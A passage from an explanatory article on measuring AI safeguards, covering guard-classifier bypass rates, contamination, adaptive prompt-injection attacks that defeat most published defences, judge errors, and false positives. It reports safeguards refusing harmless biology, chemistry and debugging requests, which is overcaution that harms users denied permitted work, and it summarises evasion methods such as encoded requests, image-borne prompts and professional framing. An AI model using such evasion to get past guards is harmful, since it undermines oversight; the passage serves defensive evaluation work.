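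Much of this disagreement comes from using one score for two purposes. The damage a jailbreak could do this week depends on what else attackers have, so the relative rating is the better guide to how quickly a company must respond. To learn whether its classifiers are improving, a company needs to know whether they blocked what they were designed to block, and that doesn't depend on anyone else's product. A CJS-0 jailbreak may also be worth fixing quickly if the same trick would work on next year's more capable model.

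The relative rating also requires someone to decide which tools count as available. Anthropic's draft counts scanners, public hacking software and comparable resources already in wide use. A company has an interest in making that list broad when the jailbreak is in its own model. An outside assessor could reduce this problem, and so could a rule that counts only what other models do without being jailbroken.

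Software security has long had similar arguments. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with two decades of scoring software flaws, mainly through the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The basic CVSS score describes the flaw itself and doesn't change as attackers' tools improve, while separate measures cover how likely an attack is.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system in the style of CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope and how easily attackers can use them (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Added capability can be measured only against a starting point, so companies that adopt the system will still have to agree on what to assume attackers already have.

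## What test sets show about bypass

Red-teaming is slow, and its results depend on who attacks, so developers also test their layers on fixed sets of prompts. In the simplest test, people label each prompt harmful or harmless, the guard classifies them, and software counts the errors. If the set has 100 harmful prompts and the guard flags 90, its bypass rate on that set is 10%. To test a whole system, testers send it prepared attacks, and a judge, usually another AI model, decides which attacks succeeded.

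These tests are easy to repeat and use the same prompts for every guard. Researchers often use public sets such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which contain harmful requests, and AgentDojo, which contains planted instructions. But a guard can have a low bypass rate on a fixed set without being very effective.

### Prompts the guard may have seen before

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guards on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that its developers may have trained it on the public prompts, a problem known as contamination.

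The two sets also differ in their mix of prompts, with 500 harmless prompts in the public set and only ten in the new one. A guard that lets nearly everything through would do reasonably well on the public set and terribly on the new one, even if it had never encountered either. Young's totals allow an estimate of how many harmful prompts each guard caught. The ranges in the table allow for any result on the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

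| Guard | Correct, all public prompts | Correct, all new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. Nearly all of its drop came from the different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts in the two sets. Qwen3Guard's catch rate for harmful prompts fell by more than 50 points, so the difference in proportions explains very little of its drop in accuracy.

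Contamination could be the cause, but the new prompts were also harder. Many placed a request in a professional setting, such as a research project or a security audit, and used no openly harmful words. The 28 prompts with a business setting got past the guards 87% of the time. Some of the labels are also debatable. One of Young's example prompts asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access), and a guard that allows this question has arguably made no mistake.

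Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination. A better test would include new prompts that are as blunt as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of those, the difficulty of Young's prompts would be the more likely explanation, but if it missed most of them, contamination would be more likely.

A similar problem affects *GuardNet* (2026), which reports that a detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlaps with public data and zero on JailbreakBench. The paper interprets this as memorisation. But the detector is designed to find attempts to override a model's instructions, while JailbreakBench's harmful prompts mostly ask for something harmful directly, so the detector could score zero without having memorised anything. *When Benchmarks Lie* also found that ProtectAI's detector caught no directly harmful requests.

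Developers can check for contamination by searching their training data for the test prompts. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports such a check on a guard for AI agents. The training data and the test material shared no sequence of ten or more words. This is good evidence that the training data contained no exact copies of the test material, but the search would miss paraphrases.

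Young recommends judging guards mainly by how little their accuracy falls on new prompts. By that measure Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B is the best of the group, with a drop of only 6.5 points, but it caught only about half the harmful prompts, whether new or not. The catch rate on new prompts is a more useful measure, because a guard that guessed at random would also show no drop.

Scores can also depend on how the tester sets up the guard. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven wordings of its instructions. Two other guards sometimes answered the request instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Some of these answers contained the harmful material requested.

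### Refusals that belong to the model

The paper *0%, 45%, or 99%* counts refusals by WildGuard, a guard that reads only text, separately from refusals by the model. When WildGuard blocks a prompt, the system returns a fixed message and the model never receives the prompt. The researchers could therefore count the guard's blocks exactly, then use a judge to count the model's refusals among the remaining prompts.

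The tests covered two models that accept both text and images. The text attacks disguised each request with one of two encodings. The table gives results per 100 prompts.

| What the guard read | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The encoded attack, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
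| The plain request behind the attack | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In one of the four pairings in the middle row, the guard blocked 28 prompts and the model refused 34, so the guard accounted for 45% of the 62 prompts stopped.

This share doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevented. Without the guard, 57 of the 100 attacks in that pairing succeeded, and with it 48 did. The guard blocked 28 attacks but prevented only about nine successes, because most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway. In the other three pairings, it prevented between 14 and 20 successes.

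The 0% in the first row reflects the blind spot for images described earlier. WildGuard received the same placeholder sentence every time, so its verdict couldn't change with the image. It blocked all 100 harmful requests when they were sent as ordinary text.

Whether this gap leads to harm depends on the model. When the requests were in images, a text-only guard blocked none of the 100, but one of the models refused 91 of them itself. With a guard that reads images, the system refused all 100, and the guard produced 99 of those refusals. The two systems had similar refusal rates even though only one guard caught the requests. The second model was much more willing to answer. Attacks in images succeeded 60% of the time with no guard, 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, and 2% with the guard that reads images.

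The 99% in the last row could not happen in real use. If an attacker encodes a request, a deployed guard receives the encoded version. But a benchmark also stores the original request so that the judge knows what the attacker wanted, and the test software can give the guard this original by mistake. This mistake made WildGuard appear to reduce attack success by 38 to 59 percentage points, when the real reduction was 9 to 20.

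This mistake is easy to make because a widely used benchmark stores the original request and the attack version side by side without marking which one the attacker sent. The researchers found no published results inflated by the mistake, but it greatly changed their own results for ECSO, a defence that rechecks and rewrites a model's answers. ECSO's largest reduction in attack success fell from 63 points to 3 when it received only what an attacker would send. With the original request, ECSO had been rewriting its answer to the plain question instead of dealing with the attack.

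A defence avoids this problem if it doesn't depend on interpreting the request. SemanticSmooth, for example, rewords the prompt several times and chooses among the resulting answers. It cut one attack's success rate from 57% to 2%, regardless of which version of the request the software gave it.

### Attackers who adjust to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks, which fixed test sets leave out. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

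For each defence, the researchers followed the original test as closely as they could and chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. Most were automated searches that proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people. The researchers did not tightly limit computing power, because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. They checked the successful attacks by hand.

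| Defence | How it works | Success with fixed attacks | Success with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasises the user's instructions | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known kinds of attack | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filters | – | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | – | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

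Many of the injections that got past filters such as Meta's PromptGuard contained nothing obviously suspicious, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also have flagged harmless text much more often.

The automated search had an advantage because it received each filter's confidence score after every attempt. Users of a public chatbot normally learn only that it refused, and sometimes why. But the people in the contest still got past every filter with much less feedback than the automated search had.

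None of the twelve defences was a large cascade like Anthropic's, so the study doesn't give a bypass rate for one. But it is strong evidence that a near-zero bypass rate on fixed attacks hardly predicts what a determined attacker can do. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against people who don't try very hard.

Later tests mostly agree, but a low attack success rate doesn't always show that a defence works. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new injections for AgentDojo's tasks and adapts them to the defence. The fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3% of attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so even a defence that did nothing would have appeared to block nearly every attack on that model. The adaptive attack succeeded more often against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed one. It did worse than the fixed attack against a few weak defences, so a tester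 should run both.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that fixed attacks rarely broke. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks covered only 40 of them, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable. A 50% rate on those 40 is 20 successes, which would be under 5% of all 420 cases if none of the other 380 could have been broken. The true rate across all 420 is probably between those two figures.

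The measured success rate of attacks also depends on which model writes them. *MetaPI* (2026) tested injections written by different language models, and the success rate was only 29% when a GPT model wrote them, because it often refused to help. A tester who used only that model would make every defence look stronger. In the main tests, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, no defence combined strong security with good performance on ordinary tasks.

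One defence did hold up in a long adaptive test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary software, which examined each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This task probably suits such a check unusually well, because the operator knows in advance what the secrets are, whereas nobody could list every harmful answer about chemistry.

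Defences that control an agent with fixed rules, such as CaMeL and Progent, may also be harder to bypass through repeated attempts, because an attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules permit rather than fool a classifier. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the developers of these systems have attacked their own work, but that nobody has independently tested all of them with a common set of adaptive attacks. The low attack success rates reported for them on AgentDojo therefore need the same caution as the original results for the twelve defences.

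### When the judge is wrong

An attack success rate also depends on how success is judged. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. When three general-purpose models acted as judges, 81% to 94% of the answers they flagged were harmful, but they found between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers.

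Because of these differences, a developer could make a guard look many times better just by changing the judge. For every 100 truly harmful answers in that set, the trained classifier would count about 117 successes, while the general-purpose judge that found only 6% would count six or seven.

Even a small false-positive rate matters when an attacker makes many attempts and the tester counts one success as enough. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless answers as harmful. If an attack produces 100 harmless answers and the errors are independent, the judge has an 87% chance of counting at least one as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a case in which the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest one after correction for false positives. It recommends collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first.

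The WildGuard test has a similar problem. In the pairing with 28 blocks and 34 model refusals, another judge counted 48 successful attacks. These add up to 110 outcomes from 100 prompts, so at least ten answers must have been counted as both refusals and successes. This overlap makes the refusal and success figures less certain, but it doesn't affect the count of the guard's blocks, which is exact.

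### The resilience gap

Some systems give harmful answers even when nobody attacks them. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, therefore tests each system on plain harmful requests and then on the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks. It calls the difference the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers without attack − share of safe answers under attack

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) used this measure on 39 text models in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*. The share of safe answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a gap of 19.8 percentage points. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 requests in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. Maple and colleagues warn that the smaller gap is not good evidence of progress,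 because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

An average gap can hide large differences between kinds of request. For violent crimes, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, though the first figure is uncertain because it represents only three answers out of 192. The average also combines strong and weak attacks, so adding attacks that rarely work lowers it. The most effective category of attack produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, almost twice the overall rate, and an attacker who knew this would use that category.

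Three of the eight models had a negative gap, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused, failed to understand the rewritten request, or given harmful answers in a form the judge couldn't read. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which explanation is right. If a model refuses anything written like a jailbreak, it may also refuse harmless prompts in the same style.

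Another weakness is the judge, which missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones in a sample labelled mostly by one person. If those error rates applied to the whole benchmark, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would still have a measured unsafe rate of 37.9%. Both overall rates are far below that, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark than in the sample. The published error rates are therefore unsuitable for correcting the 7.57-point gap.

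A small gap can also be a bad sign. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of plain requests and 52% of jailbreaks has a gap of only two points. To assess a guard, a tester needs the rates themselves, with and without the guard. Suppose they are as follows:

| Share of unsafe answers | Plain requests | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10% | 40% |
| Model with guard | 2% | 12% |

The guard prevents unsafe answers to 8% of plain requests and 28% of attacks, which reduces the resilience gap from 30 points to 10. The bottom row alone shows how safe the system was, but not whether the guard was worth having.

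### What a bypass report should state

The 12% in that example would mean little unless the tester also published five kinds of information. Suppose the test used 1,000 attacks.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The result without the guard | The same attacks succeeded 400 times against the model alone. |
| What each component contributed | The guard blocked 600 attacks and the model refused 250 of the rest. Another 30 failed for other reasons, and 120 succeeded. |
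| The channels covered | The guard read typed prompts and final answers, exactly as it does in use. It did not read images or web pages. |
| The attacker's budget | Ten testers had two days each. They could adjust their attacks to the guard, but learned only whether the system refused. |
| The judge's error | People labelled 300 answers. The judge missed 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly counted 5% of the harmless ones. |

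The budget can also be stated in money, as in Timm and colleagues' estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Readers need to be able to tell whether the attackers tried for an afternoon or a month, and whether they knew what they were attacking.

With the judge's error rates, a reader can correct the result. The judge counted 120 successes among the 400 attacks that the guard let through, or 30%. If x is the true share, then

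0.30 = 0.90x + 0.05(1 − x)

This gives x = 29%, or about 118 successes, so the original 12% was nearly right. If the judge had missed half of the harmful answers instead of 10%, the same count would imply about 222 successes and a true rate of 22%.

Like any detection rate, a bypass rate should be reported with the false-positive rate at the same threshold. In one set of tests in the paper *0%, 45%, or 99%*, the set-up with the lowest attack success on Google's Gemini models refused 74% to 100% of comparable harmless requests.

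## Measuring false positives and their cost

A guard that blocks everything has a bypass rate of zero but makes the service unusable, so operators also report how often their checks interfere with harmless use. These figures are hard to compare because some are shares of harmless prompts, others of all traffic, and others of whole sessions.

### Prompts, traffic and sessions

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless material that a check flags. Calculating it requires knowing which material is harmless, so it usually comes from a labelled test set. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the check flags, rightly or wrongly, and an operator can calculate it directly from logs. The interruption rate is the share of sessions with at least one flag, where a session is one conversation or one run of an agent.

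Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges in 50,000 sessions of 20 exchanges each, and 100 of the exchanges are harmful. The check flags 500 exchanges, 80 of them correctly, and no session has more than one flag.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 420 false flags / 999,900 harmless exchanges | 0.042% |
| Flag rate | 500 flags / 1,000,000 exchanges | 0.05% |
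| Interruption rate | 500 interrupted sessions / 50,000 sessions | 1% |

The flag rate, the false-positive rate and the interruption rate all describe the same check. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the flag rate is a rough upper limit on the false-positive rate. The interruption rate can be many times higher than either.

### How small rates add up over a session

If a check wrongly flags a share f of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless sessions it interrupts after n checks is

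1 − (1 − f)^n

An agent may need hundreds of steps to finish a task. If it goes through 200 independent checks, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%.

| False-positive rate per check | 20 checks | 200 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.05% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 18% | 63% |
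| 0.4% | 7.7% | 55% | 98% |

The last row uses the rate Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode on its staff's work, although auto mode sends only some actions to its classifier. If a session has 200 checks, interrupting no more than 1% of sessions would require each check to wrongly flag only about one in 20,000 harmless steps.

Real errors are rarely independent. An agent repairing a hospital's login software handles passwords at nearly every step, so if one step looks suspicious, the next probably will too. With a 0.1% rate and 200 checks, the average is 0.2 false flags per session whatever the correlation, but correlated flags fall in fewer sessions:

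share of sessions interrupted = average flags per session / average flags per interrupted session

If flags come in bursts of ten, the check interrupts 2% of sessions. If all 200 checks in a session give the same result, it interrupts 0.1%. The rate is highest, at 20%, when no session has more than one flag, so the 18% for independent errors is close to the worst case.

But correlation also makes it harder to get past an interruption by retrying. If errors were independent, a user could resend the same step and almost certainly get through. Because they are correlated, the person repairing the login software would probably be stopped again.

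Correlated false positives also concentrate interruptions on particular users. Suppose 1% of sessions involve security work, and a check wrongly flags 10% of the steps in those sessions and nothing elsewhere. Its average false-positive rate is still 0.1%, and it interrupts only 1% of sessions, but these include practically every 200-step security session.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Most ordinary prompts contain nothing that could confuse a check, so they are a poor test of whether it interprets prompts correctly. Researchers have therefore built test sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The best known is XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024). It has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), which a check that reacts to the word "kill" would wrongly block. It also has 200 unsafe prompts to catch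 checks that allow everything.

OR-Bench, which Cui, Chiang and colleagues published in 2024, has about 80,000 prompts. Language models wrote them by turning harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound suspicious, and other models checked the results. A harder subset contains about 1,000 prompts that leading models of the time often refused.

These sets help identify what kind of wording confuses a check, but they can't predict how often users will meet a false positive. Suppose a check wrongly flags 20% of hard prompts and 0.02% of ordinary ones. If one prompt in 1,000 is hard, the overall rate is about 0.04%, and hard prompts cause half of the false flags. If one in 100 is hard, the rate is about 0.22%. The test set provides the 20% figure, but real traffic is needed to measure how common hard prompts are.

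A small test set also can't measure a very low rate. If a check flags none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, its true rate on such prompts could be as high as about 1.2%. A check with a rate of 0.05% would flag, on average, one prompt in 2,000. Both sets consist of single prompts, so they can't show whether a check will stop an agent at step 150 of a long task.

The subject of the test questions matters too. A classifier for chemical weapons is unlikely to flag a question about stopping a program, so a good XSTest score is little evidence of how often it wrongly flags chemistry students. Measuring that requires harmless questions about chemistry.

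### Shadow deployment and the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%

A shadow deployment uses real traffic, so it avoids the problem of unrealistic prompts. In a month-long shadow deployment that began on 1 December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's cascade with a probe would have refused 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The 0.05% figure is a flag rate, and nobody had labelled the traffic as harmful or harmless. To estimate the false-positive rate, reviewers would have to read a sample of the flagged exchanges. If they read 100 and found 80 harmless, the false-positive rate would be about 0.04%. They would still not know how many harmful exchanges the check had missed, because they would not have read any of the 99.95% of traffic it didn't flag.

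A shadow deployment also can't show how users would react to a block. Some would reword the question, and others would switch to a competitor. Because nothing is blocked, a flagged conversation continues and may be flagged again, whereas a real refusal might have ended it. One month may not represent a whole year, especially if it includes a holiday when many biology students stop working.

The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for Anthropic's first classifiers, which would be an 87% drop. But the paper's table also includes a rebuilt version of the older design, which has separate input and output classifiers, and its refusal rate was far below 0.38%.

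| System | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, 2025 original | 0.38% |
| Separate input and output classifiers, rebuilt for comparison | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier, then larger one | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 0.050% |

The final system cut refusals by about 32% compared with the rebuilt version, so most of the fall from 0.38% happened before Anthropic changed the design. A stricter threshold is a likely reason, because the developers set the rebuilt version to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, while one of the limits for the original allowed an increase of 0.5 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues also described their 0.38% as an increase over Claude's ordinary refusals, which is not quite the same as a flag rate.

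The final system also refused 39% more traffic than the two-classifier cascade it replaced. Adding the probe meant the safeguards needed much less compute and possibly made them harder to break, but these figures provide no evidence that it made them less intrusive.

Even the figures in the table aren't strictly comparable. According to the paper's appendix, the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment, but according to the main text, the final system's rate comes from the month-long shadow test. The systems also protected different Claude models, whose users may have asked about different things.

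The first two rebuilt systems also show that a public data set can be a poor predictor of refusal rates in real use. Both had thresholds that gave the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, but one refused 0.073% of production traffic and the other 0.038%.

### Misses and false positives in 18 guard models

Anthropic doesn't publish a full set of miss and false-positive rates for these systems, but outside researchers can measure both for guards that anyone can download. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such guards on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The harmful prompts covered nine kinds of risk, and the safe ones came from WildChat. Four models, including two altered to suppress refusals, answered the prompts. This produced 5,000 usable sets, each containing a prompt, the model's reasoning and its answer. Three other models voted on whether each part was safe, and people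 reviewed the cases where no voter could quote evidence for the majority's verdict.

The guards differed greatly in which mistake they made more often. Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's LlamaGuard-2 wrongly flagged much more than they missed. LlamaGuard-4, WildGuard and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model did the reverse. The table gives the results that Wu and colleagues considered best balanced.

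| Guard | What it read | Harmful material missed | Harmless material flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | Prompts | 9.58% | 9.11% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Reasoning | 13.65% | 15.77% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Answers | 10.60% | 14.76% |

Each guard was tested at only one operating point. ShieldGemma might flag less and miss more with a higher threshold, so the results don't show whether it is a worse detector or a stricter one.

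Reasoning was the hardest material for most guards to classify. Their average F1 score was 75.75% on prompts, 70.53% on answers and 66.31% on reasoning. Developers train most guards on prompts and answers. A model may also discuss a harmful plan in its reasoning while deciding to refuse, so a guard has to determine whether the discussion itself is dangerous.

A guard that can't tell safe reasoning from unsafe can still get a respectable F1 score on a test like this. About 46% of the reasoning was unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have a precision of 46%, a catch rate of 100% and an F1 score of about 63%. Six of the 18 guards scored below 63% on reasoning, and the average was only about three points above it.

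Even the best-balanced guards would cause serious trouble if every flag led to a refusal. With a false positive rate of 14.76%, YuFeng-XGuard would wrongly flag nearly 148,000 of every million harmless answers. On TRACE, 83% of its flags on answers were correct, but only because 45% of the answers were unsafe. If 100 in every million answers were harmful, only about 0.06% of its flags would be correct.

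PolyGuard's false-positive rate of 9.11% is about 90 times the 0.1% that Anthropic allowed its classifiers on WildChat. Much of the difference may come from what the guards are meant to catch. Anthropic's classifiers target help with a few kinds of weapon, while TRACE also covers hate speech, privacy, and poor medical or financial advice. Under a broader policy, more ordinary conversation resembles prohibited content. In one of TRACE's examples, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice.

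In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the content filters of three commercial AI platforms and found large differences in how often they blocked harmless prompts. Requests to review computer code were a common source of these false positives. Palo Alto Networks sells security products for AI systems, so it has an interest in showing that the platforms' own filters fall short.

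### Fable 5's record

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that the company had prioritized robustness and coverage over precision so that it could release the model sooner.

The 5% figure can't be compared with the 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If sessions had 20 independent exchanges, a flag rate of 0.05% per exchange would interrupt about 1% of sessions, and a rate of about 0.26% would interrupt 5%. Fable's safeguards also covered many more subjects.

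Safeguards that trigger 5% of the time on average can still trigger nearly every time for a few users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results from two companies that tested Fable. Artificial Analysis found that Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

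On the science test GPQA Diamond, Fable scored 93.18% when Opus's answers to flagged questions counted and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. If both scores come from the same run, Opus correctly answered 37.6% of the questions after a flag, so the classifiers flagged at least that share of the test. The higher score is closer to what someone using Anthropic's apps would get, while the lower one is closer to what a company would get from the API by default, without a fallback.

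A smaller test, seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, suggests that blocked questions could be basic. It used 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. Fable's safeguards blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
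| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36% mostly reflects which subjects the tester chose, since mathematics alone would have given 0% and high-school biology 100%. The test is anonymous and undated, and it measured only one version of the safeguards. With 15 questions per subject, chance could explain why high-school biology was blocked more often than virology. But the high block rate for biology is consistent with Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology at launch.

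The safeguards became stricter for programmers when Fable returned on 1 July. They wrongly flagged more routine coding, but Anthropic did not give a rate for the increase. The personal blog rentierdigital reports that a project called BridgeMind reran its coding tests the next day, and that nine of 12 debugging tasks went to Opus 4.8. The debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9.

The blog attributes most of that fall to the nine tasks, which it says scored zero. That can't be the full explanation, because even perfect scores on the other three would bring the average across all 12 to only 25.0. The test is also tiny, but it shows that a safeguard most users rarely encounter can affect most of the work in one category.

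Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August by rewriting its constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulting experts, and retraining the classifier on new data. In the company's own tests, this cut biology fallbacks by 85%. At least 85% of the earlier fallbacks had therefore been for requests that Anthropic was now willing to let Fable answer, and some of the remaining 15% may also have been unjustified. The company says it checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve either a treatment or a weapon), but it doesn't say how many more such requests now get through.

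The next change came with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. The 85% figure probably refers to the August improvement, since Fable 5.1 launched with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

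Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 confirms the direction of the cybersecurity change. Staff sampled cybersecurity conversations from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 had, but more than Opus 5 did. Using Opus traffic was sensible because security workers whom Fable kept blocking may have stopped using it, in which case a sample of Fable's own traffic would have missed many of the users most affected by false positives.

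The system card counts a use as a false positive only if the classifier "is not intended to block" it. By that definition, a harmless request that Anthropic deliberately blocks as a precaution may not be a false positive, but in August the company used the term for such requests. A falling false-positive rate could therefore mean fewer interruptions or just a narrower definition.

The system card's finding that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects could also mislead. Anthropic ran that test on Mythos 5.1, so the result measures the model's own caution and leaves out the classifiers that interrupt people using Fable.

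Comparing Fable with Mythos on the same tasks is a better way to measure how much the classifiers reduce performance, because only the safeguards differ. The difference in performance still includes the effect of blocks that Anthropic intends. On tests of writing software exploits, for example, Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 because its classifiers consistently send that work to Opus 4.8. A gap between Fable and Mythos on routine debugging would be much better evidence of false positives.

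### How large a safety margin is worth having

Security workers have particular reason to object to these blocks, because much of their ordinary work looks like an attack. Fortune (2026) reports that some users found Fable 5's safeguards too strict for coding, cybersecurity and some biological research. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

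Fable 5.1 addresses part of this complaint. It allows anyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. But a hospital that wants to check an old medical device may have only the compiled program, and Fable 5.1 would block its request along with an attacker's.

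Anthropic defends its safety margin by comparing the harm on each side. A biologist sent to a weaker model loses some quality or time, while helping someone make a biological weapon could be catastrophic. Suppose a wrongful flag costs C, a missed harmful request costs H, and a request has a probability p of being harmful. Flagging it is worthwhile when the expected harm prevented exceeds the expected cost to harmless users:

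p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H)

If a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrongful flag, the operator should flag any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. Flagging requests with a 0.1% chance would then be worthwhile, even though 999 of every 1,000 flags would be wrong. A high false-positive rate on such requests is therefore not proof that an operator has chosen badly.

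The argument is weakest when an attacker can get equally good help from another model, because H should include only the harm that the flag prevents. H is then smaller, and it justifies a smaller margin. In Anthropic's own tests, other models could reproduce everything in the Amazon report that led to the July classifier, so the case for that classifier's extra flags on debugging is much weaker than the case for caution about biological weapons.

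C also depends on what happens after the flag. If the request falls back to a good model, C is low for someone asking a single question. It is higher for someone whose agent stops halfway through a day's work. Constantin reports that harmless requests caused some Fable users' sessions to stop mid-task.

Anthropic also argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable's general release, by its estimate, for weeks or months. For an accountant, an early release with biology blocked was clearly better than no release. A biologist gained much less, since most of their questions went to Opus, which they could already use. But they lost little compared with waiting, provided that the broad safeguard was temporary. The August change supports Anthropic's claim that it was temporary for students and patients, but not yet for professional drug developers.

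## How layers, monitoring and red-teaming work together

Every check described so far misses some attacks, so companies combine several and call this "defence in depth". How much this helps depends on whether the checks miss the same attacks. Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks might miss only 1% together, but would still miss 10% if both miss the same ones.

### What two checks miss together

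The joint miss rate depends on how often each check fails and how strongly their failures are correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two checks that read the same input:

joint miss rate = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2))

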